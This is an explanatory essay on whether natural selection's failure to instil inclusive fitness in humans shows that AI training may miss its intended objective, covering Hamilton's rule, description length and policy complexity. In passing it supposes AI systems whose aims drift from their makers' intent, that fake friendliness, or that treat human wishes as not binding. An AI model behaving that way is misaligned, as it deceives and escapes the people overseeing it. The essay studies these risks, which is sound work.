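# Inclusive fitness as a simple objective that natural selection failed to instill

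## What is the claim that selection missed a simple target?

Inclusive fitness is a measure of how much an organism contributes to reproduction, both its own and that of its relatives. Evolutionary biologists use it to explain why animals sometimes help one another even when doing so reduces their own chances of reproducing. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) point out that natural selection has favored whatever raised inclusive fitness for as long as there have been animals, yet humans, the only species able to understand the concept, mostly do not care about it. People want food, sex, company and status, but almost nobody wants to spread their genes as an end in itself. These writers argue that if selection failed to instill such a simple objective in humans, nobody should count on an AI system to adopt the objective its developers train it on.

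### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Many genes come in several versions, called alleles. Suppose one allele gives a hare slightly better hearing. Hares that carry it escape more foxes and leave more young on average, so the allele becomes more common with each generation. Fitness, in its plain sense, is the number of offspring an individual can expect to have. Selection favors better hearing only if it raises that number.

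The plain sense leaves some behavior unexplained. A worker honey bee has no offspring and spends her life gathering food for her mother's larvae. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that an allele causing this behavior can spread through the bee's relatives, who are likely to carry it too. The philosopher Hannah Rubin describes his calculation in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024). An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of its own offspring, minus those due to its neighbors' help, plus the offspring it causes others to have, each weighted by relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

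Hamilton's rule follows from this. Selection favors a helpful act when

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them.

Suppose two sister birds can each raise two chicks alone. One of them raises one chick fewer so that she can carry food to her sister's nest, and the sister raises five chicks instead of two. Here c = 1, b = 3 and r = 1/2, so rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, and an allele that inclines birds to give such help will spread. The helper's inclusive fitness is 1 + (1/2 × 3) = 2.5, against 2 if she had kept to her own nest. Her sister's is still 2, because the three extra chicks are credited to the helper. If the same effort had produced only one extra chick, rb would have been 0.5 and the allele would have died out. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have joked that he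 would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Those are the break-even numbers, since 2 × 1/2 and 8 × 1/8 both equal 1.

Relatedness measures how much more likely two individuals are to share an allele than two drawn at random from the population, which is easy to confuse with the share of genes they have in common. Rubin gives one exact version: the probability that the recipient carries the allele if the helper does, minus the probability that the recipient carries it if the helper does not. Suppose 90 percent of a population carries an allele, in a species where each individual has a single copy of each gene and gets it from either parent with equal chance. Half the time, a carrier's sibling got its copy from the same parent and so certainly has the allele. The other half of the time, it has the allele with 90 percent probability, so the overall probability is 95 percent.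 For a non-carrier's sibling, the same calculation gives 45 percent. The difference is one half, and it would still be one half if the allele were rare. The subtraction matters because help that goes to carriers and non-carriers alike doesn't increase the allele's share of the population.

### The claim

"Simple" has a technical sense in this debate. It means having a short description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies a thing. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a tiny description length, since a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The exact figure depends on the reference language, meaning the programming language or stock of concepts used to write the description. People who call inclusive fitness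 simple mean that rb − c fits on a line, though that line relies on words like "offspring" that a program would also have to define.

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why evolution did not build creatures that care only about inclusive fitness. Such a creature would eat because it had worked out that food leads to descendants, and would stop eating candy once candy no longer helped. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became more of a burden than a help to her family, and then kill herself. Yudkowsky thinks such a mind is possible in principle, but humans ended up with many separate desires. He describes this as "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire," where a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. He attributes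 the result to selection's inability to redesign a brain from scratch and to early brains that could work only with short-term rewards.

By 2022 Yudkowsky was making the point in machine-learning terms. Developers train an AI system with a loss function, a formula that measures how far the system's outputs fall short, and the training procedure adjusts the system to reduce the loss. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection did the same to our ancestors, with inclusive fitness as the measure. He concludes that optimization "even on a very exact, very simple loss function" need not produce a mind that pursues what the function measures. He calls the human case the only one we know of, and gives a theoretical reason to expect the same result again. A false belief sooner or later harms the creature that holds it, but a goal that merely coincides with fitness under present conditions does not,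 because the creature behaves as well as a true fitness-seeker would until conditions change.

Nate Soares, the institute's president, used the same history that year to argue that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment. In other words, as situations grow less like those of training, the AI will stay competent after its aims have stopped matching what its makers intended. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they could not have worked out that either act helped spread their genes. Humans can work this out, but they did not switch to eating and mating for the sake of their genes. They kept the old wants and used their new intelligence to satisfy them. Soares thinks that, in general, many different kinds of training push a mind toward accurate thinking and effective planning but leave it free to plan for almost any goal.

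In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares uses a hypothetical offer to test whether people value inclusive fitness. You die now, and an entity made of your atoms takes your place and does everything physically possible for the inclusive fitness of your particular genes. A person who valued fitness above all would find the offer close to the best imaginable, but Soares expects most readers to be appalled. The test is good at ruling out fitness as anyone's overriding goal. It is less good at ruling out that people value fitness dimly, as one value among several, since people also turn down offers that would trade everything else they care about for something they love.

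Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wide audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to it, gives the example of a squirrel, which stores nuts because it has an urge to hoard them, not because it plans to survive the winter, mate in spring and pass on its genes. Such a plan would take a brain with concepts of winter, food and mating and of the links between them, and squirrels had to get through winters long before any such brain existed. The supplement describes passing on genes as the "single, unified objective" for which our ancestors were "trained", and says that the jumble of motives humans ended up with is very different from it. A footnote makes a fairly large concession, that natural selection "is not a particularly simple or unified process".

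Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Over a very long time, natural selection favored organisms according to one quantity, inclusive fitness.
2. Inclusive fitness has a short description.
3. Selection eventually produced minds, human ones, that can understand inclusive fitness and plan for distant ends.
4. Those minds do not pursue inclusive fitness for its own sake. They pursue proxies, things that went along with fitness under past conditions.
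5. So a process can optimize minds hard for a simple objective without giving them that objective (from 1 to 4).
6. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the respects that matter, because it too reshapes a mind's inner workings according to outward results.
7. So developers who train a powerful AI on an objective, even a simple one, should not expect the AI to go on pursuing it when circumstances change.

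Step 5 is only the claim that such a miss can happen, and one real case is enough to establish that. Step 7 also requires either the similarity in premise 6 or theoretical arguments like Yudkowsky's about beliefs and goals. Premise 2 serves the narrower purpose of answering a skeptic who dismisses the human case by saying that fitness was too complex to instill in a brain and that a simpler objective would have been easy to instill.

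### The small-target argument

Yudkowsky and others also hold that human values will be hard to give an AI because they are *not* simple. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, claims that these values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short program specifies what we would want an AI to want. Its example is someone trying to explain worthwhile happiness to a machine. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms, each receiving a high reward. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure center, then, after more, a person living in a convincing simulation. Each correction adds information the machine could not have worked out from the earlier ones, and the full specification is at least as long as all the corrections together.

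Arbital bases its expectation that no clever formula will shorten the list on a counting argument. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can shrink by more than ten bits, whatever the method. That holds for strings picked at random, which human values are not, and Arbital admits that it has no general proof that every proposed formula must fail. It adds that values are fragile, in that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve none of the value rather than 95 percent of it. On this view, the difficulty is getting a machine to *want* the right thing, because it could understand human values perfectly well and still be indifferent to them.

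Joe Rogero opens the sequence of posts *Against Muddling Through* (2025) by arguing that "good" is a smaller target than "smart". Rogero expects the difficulty of instilling a concept in an AI to scale with the concept's algorithmic complexity, because it takes more optimization to reach a particular complicated target than a particular simple one. Intelligence, in the sense of steering toward outcomes, seems to Rogero simple at its core, since it consists of finding the possible action that does best by some measure X and taking it. Human values, which would have to take the place of X, would not fit into a handful of pages. Rogero does not rest the whole case for pessimism on this difference, and says that how hard goodness is to achieve in practice matters much more.

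The essay *But exactly how complex and fragile* introduces this small-target argument as the traditional argument for thinking alignment is hard, then questions it.

### The tension between the two arguments

If goals with shorter descriptions are easier to instill, inclusive fitness should have been one of the easy ones. Natural selection had an immense amount of time to instill it, yet humans ended up wanting other things. This is a reason to doubt Arbital's claim that building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right thing were very simple to encode.

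The two arguments could both be right, since a short target could be hard to hit and a long one harder still. Yudkowsky seems to think so. In 2022 he argued that alignment has no simple core, and certainly none that AI training would find more easily than selection would have found a plain desire for inclusive fitness. But then something other than length made selection miss the short target, and the same thing may account for most of the difficulty of hitting long ones. We cannot tell from the human case alone whether the extra bits in a longer target add a great deal to the difficulty or hardly anything.

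There are two main ways to interpret this failure. One is that the difficulty of instilling an objective doesn't depend on the length of its description. It may depend instead on whether the mind already has the relevant concept when its motives form, or on whether a more convenient proxy earns the same rewards. People reliably come to love dogs, for example, though nobody has a short program that specifies a dog. If this is right, the small-target argument relies on the wrong measure of difficulty, and the length of a description of human values is not in itself a reason to despair of instilling them.

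The other reading is that selection missed the target because of its own limitations. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that the human case had causes specific to evolution. ("Sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the point when an AI's abilities begin to work far outside its training but its alignment does not.) Selection acts on a genome, which has to build a brain without specifying it in detail, whereas AI training adjusts the network's parameters directly. If such limitations caused the miss, a better optimizer might still find a short objective easy to instill, and difficulty could depend on description length after all. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ but do not find this reassuring. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, they argue that the genome's limited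 capacity is part of why humans became genuinely friendly, because a few genes could not encode a complete guide to faking friendliness, while a large neural network could.

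## How short is a description of inclusive fitness?

Both readings of the human case start from the claim that inclusive fitness has a short description, but the length of that description depends on the reference language. A theorem limits how much the choice of language can change the length, but the limit is so loose that inclusive fitness can be simpler than a sweet taste in one language and far more complex in another.

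### The invariance theorem

Let K_U(x) be the description length of x in a language U, and K_V(x) its description length in a language V. If both are general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c (no relation to the cost in Hamilton's rule) such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V, a program in the language U that reads and runs V programs. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x. This program has length K_V(x) + c, where c is the length of the interpreter and is the same for every x.

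The choice of language therefore hardly matters for long descriptions. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits and a film takes a billion, switching to U adds at most one part in 100,000. But the theorem sets no upper limit on c, which can be much longer than the entire description of a short target. Something that takes 25 bits in V might take up to 10,025 in U. Switching languages can also change which of two short targets has the shorter description. Their order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap between their lengths exceeds the combined length of two interpreters, one in each direction.

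Even a small constant can have large effects, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes when the task is only to predict a sequence, but this guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that acts. For any computable rule of behavior, Leike and Hutter construct a language that makes AIXI follow it. In that language, a heavily weighted environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward forever after the agent breaks it. AIXI therefore never breaks the rule, and never learns that doing so wouldn't end its rewards. The new language needs to lengthen ordinary programs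 by at most ten bits to keep AIXI following the rule whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

### One target in three languages

Suppose three programming languages differ only in their built-in words. Programs in all three read the same record of every atom's position at every moment and return a score. We want one program that scores an animal's inclusive fitness and another that scores how much sweetness it has tasted.

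The first language is that of population genetics, with words for alleles, individuals, offspring, populations, relatedness, costs and benefits. If it has 32 words, each takes five bits, so the five words of "r × b − c" take 25 bits. A description of sweetness would be far longer, because the language has no words for tongues, sugar or nerves.

The second language is bare physics, with words only for atoms, distances and times. In this language, the fitness program must first define a gene, including which stretch of a DNA molecule counts as one gene and which changes turn it into a different allele. It must also define a copy, since two molecules can have the same sequence by chance, and a molecule inherits its sequence only if it was built using the other as a template. Descent is a chain of such copying that passes through bodies, so the program needs a rule for where one body ends and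 the next begins. That rule must determine, for example, whether a strawberry plant's runner is an offspring or part of the parent. The program also needs a boundary around the population to calculate an average, and a way to work out what would have happened if the animal had acted differently to calculate costs and benefits. The sweetness program is long as well, since it has to identify sugar molecules, the receptors they bind to and the nerve signals that follow. Nobody has written either program, and it isn't obvious which would be shorter.

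The third language has words for the signals an animal's body sends to its brain: sweet, bitter, warm, hungry, in pain, and some simple shapes and smells. Sweetness is a single word of five bits. No sense detects an allele or a line of descent, so the fitness program has to build these ideas up almost entirely from atoms, as in the physics language. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits, a figure invented for the example. The description of fitness is then 2,000 times longer than that of sweetness, although it was much the shorter of the two in the geneticist's language. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, and it implies that an interpreter for the geneticist's language, written in the language of the senses, takes at least 9,975 bits, almost 400 times as many as the geneticist's whole description of fitness.

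The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a related point in a comment on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Turner thinks complexity is probably relative to the learning process and its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some things more readily than others. Turner takes the fact that humans ended up with human values as evidence that at least one kind of learner forms such values easily. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a bit count as a fixed property of a goal, but it doesn't show whether a different kind of learner, such as a neural network, would form the same values easily.

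### What the phrase leaves open

The geneticist's 25 bits also assume that the built-in words have settled meanings, and several of them don't.

One open choice is how many generations to count. When males are scarce, a mother of sons may have no more offspring than a mother of daughters, but she will have more grandchildren, because each son can father young with several females. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, notes that models of the sex ratio may have to count grandchildren for this reason, while in other cases later generations make no difference to what selection favors.

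Another question is whether to count the offspring an animal could expect or those it actually had. Two identical hares have the same expected number of offspring, but their actual numbers differ if lightning kills one of them. In principle, the costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule are effects on expected numbers. The mathematician Benjamin Allen, in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), points out that nobody can measure expected numbers, because an animal's success depends on too many unknown events. Biologists who fit the rule to data use actual offspring instead.

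Relatedness depends on the population used for comparison. Suppose all the birds in a valley are cousins. Any two of them have a relatedness of 1/8 relative to the whole species, but zero relative to the valley, because a bird is no more likely to share an allele with its neighbor than with any other bird there. If the young compete for nest sites only within the valley, the correct figure is zero, and helping a neighbor will not spread as a behavior if it leaves the helper with fewer offspring.

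Even the usual short definition of inclusive fitness, an individual's offspring plus its relatives' offspring, each weighted by relatedness, is wrong. Rubin explains that it counts some offspring twice. Suppose two siblings help each other, each giving up one offspring and gaining two from the other's help. The popular definition gives each sibling a score of 1 + (1/2 × 1) = 1.5. Hamilton's definition removes the two offspring that each sibling gained from the other's help and gives −1 + (1/2 × 2) = 0, so helping brings no net gain. Rubin says the popular version often works as a rough guide, but using it can lead to very wrong predictions about how a population will evolve.

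Finally, it is unclear what has to be copied. Turner argues that the history of our ancestors fits "fitness for genomes" and "fitness for any pattern of information" equally well. Our ancestors could copy themselves only through DNA, so selection never favored one over the other. Today, a person could store their genome on a million hard drives, which would greatly increase their fitness by the second standard but not by the first.

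Soares had already raised a version of this objection in the post itself, asking whether evolution "wanted" us to have many descendants or many copies of our genome. He agrees that the question is nonsense because evolution can't want anything, but he doesn't think this makes the situation any better. People would not care about their genes even if evolution's goal had been perfectly clear. A powerful AI might likewise regard human wishes as too incoherent to count as clear goals, and as not binding even if they were clear.

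This successfully defends the claim that natural selection failed to instill inclusive fitness as a goal, because hardly anyone pursues fitness under *any* of these definitions. It doesn't settle how long the description is, but vagueness alone adds little to the length. Once a language can express both options, choosing between them takes one bit, so four two-way choices take four bits. Most of the length comes from defining the options.

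### When effects do not add up

A more serious difficulty is that inclusive fitness may not always be well defined. Hamilton's procedure credits each offspring to the animal whose behavior caused it, which requires that an individual's offspring can be divided among the animals that helped. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, identifies two assumptions behind this. Fitness must be a sum of separate contributions, and each contribution must depend on the genes of the animal that made it and not on those of the recipient. Alarm calls break the second assumption. A call benefits the recipient less if the recipient is also a caller, because callers reveal their own positions to predators.

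The earlier example of the sister birds, where r was 1/2 and rb − c came to 0.5, can show what this does to Hamilton's rule. Now suppose that both sisters help and some of the food goes to waste, leaving each with 0.8 fewer chicks than simple addition would predict. Rubin gives a formula for such cases:

rb − c + d[r + p(1 − r)].

The extra effect when both birds help is d, here −0.8, and p is the proportion of birds that carry the allele. The square bracket is the probability that a helper's partner is also a helper. When the allele is very rare, the total is about 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so helping spreads. When a quarter of the birds carry it, the bracket is 0.625 and the total is exactly zero, and above a quarter the allele declines. Whether selection favors helping now depends on how many other birds help, and the description has to include both d and p.

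*The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010) argued that biologists should abandon inclusive fitness. (Eusociality is the division of labor in which some members of a colony reproduce and others, like worker bees, do not.) *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot and colleagues, 2011), a reply signed by more than 130 scientists, maintained that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection. Rousset and Lion also replied, in *Much ado about nothing*. Birch notes that both camps accept that animals evolve to help their kin, but disagree about whether Hamilton's way of accounting for it is useful.

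One difficulty is that Hamilton's rule has several versions. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) distinguishes a general version that is always true, an approximate one that assumes weak selection, and a special one that needs further restrictive assumptions. The general version comes from *A general model for kin selection* (Queller, 1992), which presents it as still "simple and transparent". In this version, the benefit b and the cost c are statistics. A biologist records which individuals carry an allele, which of their partners carry it, and how many offspring each individual has, then fits a linear formula to the data and uses the fitted slopes as b and c.

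One can always fit such a formula, so the rule never fails. Birch compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. That statement is true but useless for forecasting, since anyone who has the state results already knows the winner. Birch still values the general rule as a way to sort explanations, because it separates traits that spread by benefiting their bearers from traits that spread by benefiting relatives. As a description of what selection favors, though, the rule is short only because the complications are all contained in b and c. For the sister birds, the values of b and c would change as the allele spread.

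The economist Matthijs van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, replaces the single rule with a family of them. Each way that fitness can depend on behavior has its own rule. When effects simply add up, it is Hamilton's. When there is an extra effect of both partners helping, as with the birds, the condition becomes

r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ > c,

where the first term is the ordinary benefit and the second is the joint effect, each with its own measure of relatedness. More complicated kinds of cooperation need more terms. Van Veelen shows that every rule in the family gets the direction of selection right in every case, even the one that leaves out social effects entirely. Being always correct is therefore no reason to single out Hamilton's version. What distinguishes the right rule for a given behavior is that its costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes.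 If van Veelen is right, what selection favors has no single short formula with fixed meanings, and the length of the right one varies from behavior to behavior.

Critics have also questioned whether an individual has an inclusive fitness. Allen and Nowak concluded in 2016 that it does not, because nobody can divide the joint results of cooperation among the individuals involved. Rubin mostly agrees, partly because relatedness describes a pattern across a population. She is less worried by this problem, since models of how a trait spreads may need only the fitness of the trait. The problem matters more for the argument about AI, which treats inclusive fitness as a score that an individual could have tried to maximize.

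Birch answers by separating two uses for a measure of fitness, predicting how the frequency of an allele will change and judging whether a new mutation has improved an organism. Birch grants that inclusive fitness is a poor predictor, but thinks it is better than any other measure for the second use. Suppose most birds give an alarm call with some probability, and a mutant calls slightly more often, by an amount δ. The costs and benefits of the change are proportional to δ, while the troublesome joint effect is proportional to δ². If δ is 0.01, then δ² is 0.0001, small enough to ignore, and the effects add up again. Birch then imagines selection first improving what a strategy does for the animal itself, then what it does for relatives, and finally reducing the cost of helping. Inclusive fitness rises with every improvement, while the animal's own number of offspring falls during the second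 stage.

This fits the kind of evolution that matters most here, if brains and drives arose through many small changes. Birch admits that biologists still argue about how small the changes usually are. Earlier mutations, which arose when organisms were still poorly adapted, may have had larger effects. The defense also makes it harder to treat inclusive fitness as a complete goal, because it makes inclusive fitness a standard for small departures from what the population already does. That standard gives no obvious ranking of radically new options, such as filling sperm banks or replacing oneself with a machine that spreads one's genes.

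### Are some languages privileged?

Someone who calls inclusive fitness simple can accept the invariance theorem and still object that the three languages are not equally arbitrary. Anyone who wanted to describe life on Earth as briefly as possible would define "gene" and "offspring" early, because each definition takes bits once and saves bits every time the word comes up again, from pea plants to inherited disease. Scientists who started from different places would probably arrive at much the same concepts. For someone who already has those concepts, describing inclusive fitness takes only a few more bits.

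We cannot identify the privileged language by mathematics alone. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural machine by considering how easily each machine can simulate the others. His method needed a stable set of weights over all machines, and no such set exists. One could instead accept only languages with a short interpreter in some standard language, but someone would still have to choose that standard. The case for natural concepts must therefore rest on facts about the world and about learners. That seems reasonable, and those facts do make the geneticist's language a better choice than one rigged to give fitness a long description.

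However, if a description of inclusive fitness can use a biologist's vocabulary, a description of human values has to be allowed an equally rich one. Arbital cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake, among them life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and claims that nobody could encode it in one page of Python. Nobody could encode inclusive fitness in a page of Python either, unless the code could call a library that recognized genes and offspring. Frankena's list would also fit on a page if a library recognized friendship, beauty and the other items. Inclusive fitness would probably still have a shorter description in most languages a scientist would choose, because it has few parts, while human values have many, with exceptions and trade-offs among them. But nobody knows how much shorter, and comparing fitness in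 a biologist's vocabulary with human values in raw code exaggerates the difference.

Arbital's definition gives a reason to doubt that program length alone is the right measure. It considers the possibility that a tiny program could pick out human values by simulating whole evolutionary histories until one produced something like humanity, which would make human values simple in the strict sense. Arbital sets this program aside because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. Arbital instead counts values as simple if they have a short specification relative to methods that developers could really use. By the same standard, the description of inclusive fitness should be measured in terms that a genome could use to build a brain. Sweetness already had a receptor and a nerve that the genome could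 use, but nothing similar existed for the concepts of population genetics.

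## Does a short objective make the behavior that serves it simple?

Even if a genome could encode the goal of maximizing inclusive fitness in a bird's brain in a few hundred bits, the bird would still have to decide, moment by moment, whether to eat, hide, sing or sit on its eggs. The objective, rb − c, scores outcomes but doesn't specify which action to take. For that the bird needs a policy, a rule that maps an agent's situation to its action, and a policy can be far longer than the objective it serves. Selection favors alleles because of the behavior they cause, so the length of a good policy may matter more to what evolves than the length of the objective.

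### A limit on the length of the best policy

In principle, a short objective does limit how long the best policy can be. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the general argument. To describe the best item in a finite set, write a program that lists every item, scores each one, sorts them by score and prints the first. The program needs a description of the set and a description of the scoring rule, and the rest of it has a fixed length. For policies, writing K for description length, this becomes

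K(best policy) ≤ K(objective) + K(environment) + K(search) + a constant.

The program must include the environment because it can't score a policy without simulating what happens to an agent that follows it. The search can try every policy, which takes only a few lines of code.

For an animal, the environment includes its food, predators, rivals and mates, so the environment term could be enormous even if the objective takes only 25 bits. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so a long objective can have a very simple best answer. In an example adapted from the same paper, each pair of switches on a panel is assigned an arbitrary positive number, and the score is the sum of the numbers for pairs that are both on. With thousands of pairs, the scoring rule takes many bits to write down, but the best setting is to turn every switch on.

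A more serious problem is that description length doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. The search may have a short description and still be far too slow for any real agent to carry out.

### Short rules and hard games

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. Those are nearly all the rules, but the game has 4,531,985,219,092 possible positions. Trying every policy is hopeless, because even if a player had only two moves to choose from in each of a trillion positions, and no choice in the rest, the number of policies would have about 300 billion digits.

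*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a program that works forward from the empty board to find every position that can occur, then backward from the full boards, labeling each position a win, a draw or a loss for the player about to move. A position is a win if some move leaves the opponent in a losing one. The program took 47 hours on a single processor core and produced an 89.6-gigabyte table. The table's description length is tiny by comparison, because a short program generates it, but a player who doesn't have 47 hours to run that program needs the stored table.

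Storage can replace some of the computing. Böck's search program takes 128 seconds to confirm that the first player can force a win by the 41st disc, but only 9.2 seconds with the table. The size of the problem also depends little on the length of the rules. Adding a seventh row changes one digit in the rulebook but multiplies the number of positions by about 36.

Chess has a longer rulebook and no complete table. A game starts with 32 pieces, and Lichess' *Op1*, a partial table of perfect play for positions with just eight, takes up 63 tebibytes, more than 700 times as much as Böck's. But good play doesn't require a perfect table. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 15 billion evaluations by the chess program Stockfish. The network picks moves without searching ahead, and it reached grandmaster level in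 fast online games against humans, though it didn't reproduce Stockfish's judgments perfectly. An animal might likewise manage with a policy that only approximates the best one.

Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) constructed a family of decision problems that have short descriptions and simple rewards, but whose optimal policies have no compact form of any standard kind. The result holds even if the policy is allowed to do considerably worse than the best one. This is compatible with the upper limit above, because that limit also counts slow programs that solve the whole problem from scratch before every move. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, similarly found that in many problems, small circuits with a fixed number of layers can represent how the world works and what the rewards are, but only exponentially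 large ones can represent the exact long-run value of each action. An agent may not need those values, since it only has to know which action is best.

### A foraging bird

A simple objective can lead to behavior that looks odd. For example, imagine a bird that sleeps in a tree and wants to visit every bush with ripe berries while flying the shortest possible distance. Bush A is 40 meters east of the tree, bush B is 50 meters west, and bush C is 120 meters east.

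If all three bushes have berries, always flying to the nearest remaining bush takes the bird to A, then C, then B, a total of 290 meters (40 + 80 + 170). The shortest route is B, A, C, at 220 meters (50 + 90 + 80). If C has no berries, the bird should start with A, because A then B is 130 meters and B then A is 140. So ripe berries at C, far to the east, are a reason to fly west first. This isn't stated in the objective, and an observer who saw only the bird's first move might conclude that it preferred bush B.

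The bird could produce the right moves in at least two ways. It could store a table of responses, with one row for each combination of its location and the bushes that have berries. With three bushes, there are 4 locations and 8 combinations of ripe bushes, so the table has 32 rows. Naming the next bush takes 2 bits per row, so the table takes 64 bits. Or the bird could have a goal, a planner that compares routes, and a world model, which here is just a map of distances. Suppose the goal and planner together take 2,000 bits, a figure invented for this example, and each distance takes 8 bits.

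| Bushes | Table of responses | Goal, planner and map | Orders in which to visit all the bushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 bits | 2,048 bits | 6 |
| 10 | 45,056 bits | 2,440 bits | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 110,100,480 bits | 3,680 bits | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The table is much shorter than the alternative with three bushes but 18 times longer with ten. An eleventh bush would more than double the table's length while adding only 88 bits to the map. But the table gives an answer in one step, while the planner has to search. At a million routes a second, trying every order for 20 bushes would take about 77,000 years. A planner that reuses the best routes through smaller groups of bushes needs roughly 400 million steps for the same 20, though each extra bush still more than doubles its work.

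One response is to count running time as part of a description's complexity. Levin search, a method for finding programs, does this by penalizing slow programs as well as long ones. The usual penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps. For the 77,000-year search, that is only about 61 bits, which is far too small a penalty for a search that a bird would have to finish in time to eat that day.

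A bird that can see the bushes can follow the rule "fly to the nearest bush with berries" without a table or a map. The rule adds 70 meters to its flight on some days and nothing on others. If a bigger brain would use more energy than flying the extra 70 meters, selection will favor this cruder rule.

Planning becomes more useful as an animal's tasks become more varied. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals, including multi-step ones, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment and take on different goals. A bird with three bushes and one task doesn't meet these conditions and can rely on its table. An animal that has to find food, escape predators and raise young in unfamiliar places comes closer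 to meeting them. Even then, the theorem implies only that the animal needs a world model, and its goals could still be berries and safety rather than inclusive fitness.

### Selection acts on behavior

Two birds could always make the same moves even if one looks them up in a table and the other plans the shortest flight. They would eat the same berries, fly the same distance and raise the same number of chicks, so selection could favor one over the other only through side effects, such as how much energy each brain uses. A third bird that plans to minimize wingbeats would also make the same moves if every meter takes the same number of wingbeats.

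Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as anything that turns a reward function into a policy, including a biased or foolish procedure. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy.

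Preferring short explanations doesn't solve the problem. A planner that picks the highest-scoring action, with a reward for short flights, behaves the same as one that picks the lowest-scoring action, with a reward for long flights, and the two descriptions are almost equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some of the shortest explanations of human behavior involve no real goal, such as a planner that ignores its reward.

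Armstrong and Mindermann study how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but their result also applies to selection, which depends on what animals do. Selection constrains goals even less than their theorem suggests, because they assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, whereas an animal's reproduction depends only on the situations it actually meets. Selection can therefore favor a good set of responses for millions of generations without ever favoring the goal that would explain them. A desire for inclusive fitness would spread only if it led to better behavior than the available alternatives without requiring too much brain tissue or time, and fitness is a poor reward for an animal that learns from quick feedback.

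### Does evolution favor simplicity?

There is some evidence that evolution favors things with short descriptions even when they bring no advantage. Genes affect an organism's phenotype, meaning its form and behavior, through development, and many different sets of genes can produce the same phenotype. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, compare random mutation to monkeys typing computer programs. A monkey is far likelier to hit on a short program than a long one, so the strings that short programs print turn up most often. Johnston and colleagues propose that the probability of a phenotype p arising from random genes obeys

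P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b),

where K(p) is an approximate description length and a and b depend on how genes map to phenotypes. If a is 1, each extra bit halves the maximum probability.

In simulations by Johnston and colleagues, virtual genes encoded square tiles that assembled themselves into shapes, and every shape made of 16 tiles had the same maximum fitness. There are 13,079,255 such shapes. The 17 most symmetric ones, about a millionth of the total, made up around 30 percent of the results. Selection couldn't have caused this, because all the 16-tile shapes were equally fit. Mutation produced the symmetric ones more often. The researchers found a similar bias toward simple forms in real protein complexes and RNA molecules.

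The formula assumes that there are many more possible sets of genes than phenotypes and that the rules of development are fairly simple. The evidence mostly concerns molecular shapes. The closest thing to behavior is a model of the yeast cell cycle, in which the concentration of a key molecule tends to rise and fall in simple patterns. If the same bias toward simplicity applies to the wiring of brains, mutation will tend to produce rules like "go to the nearest bush" before more elaborate ones. But Johnston and colleagues warn that the bias may be weak for complex traits that depend on many genes. They also leave open what happens when the shortest program takes a long time to run, as it does for perfect play in Connect Four.

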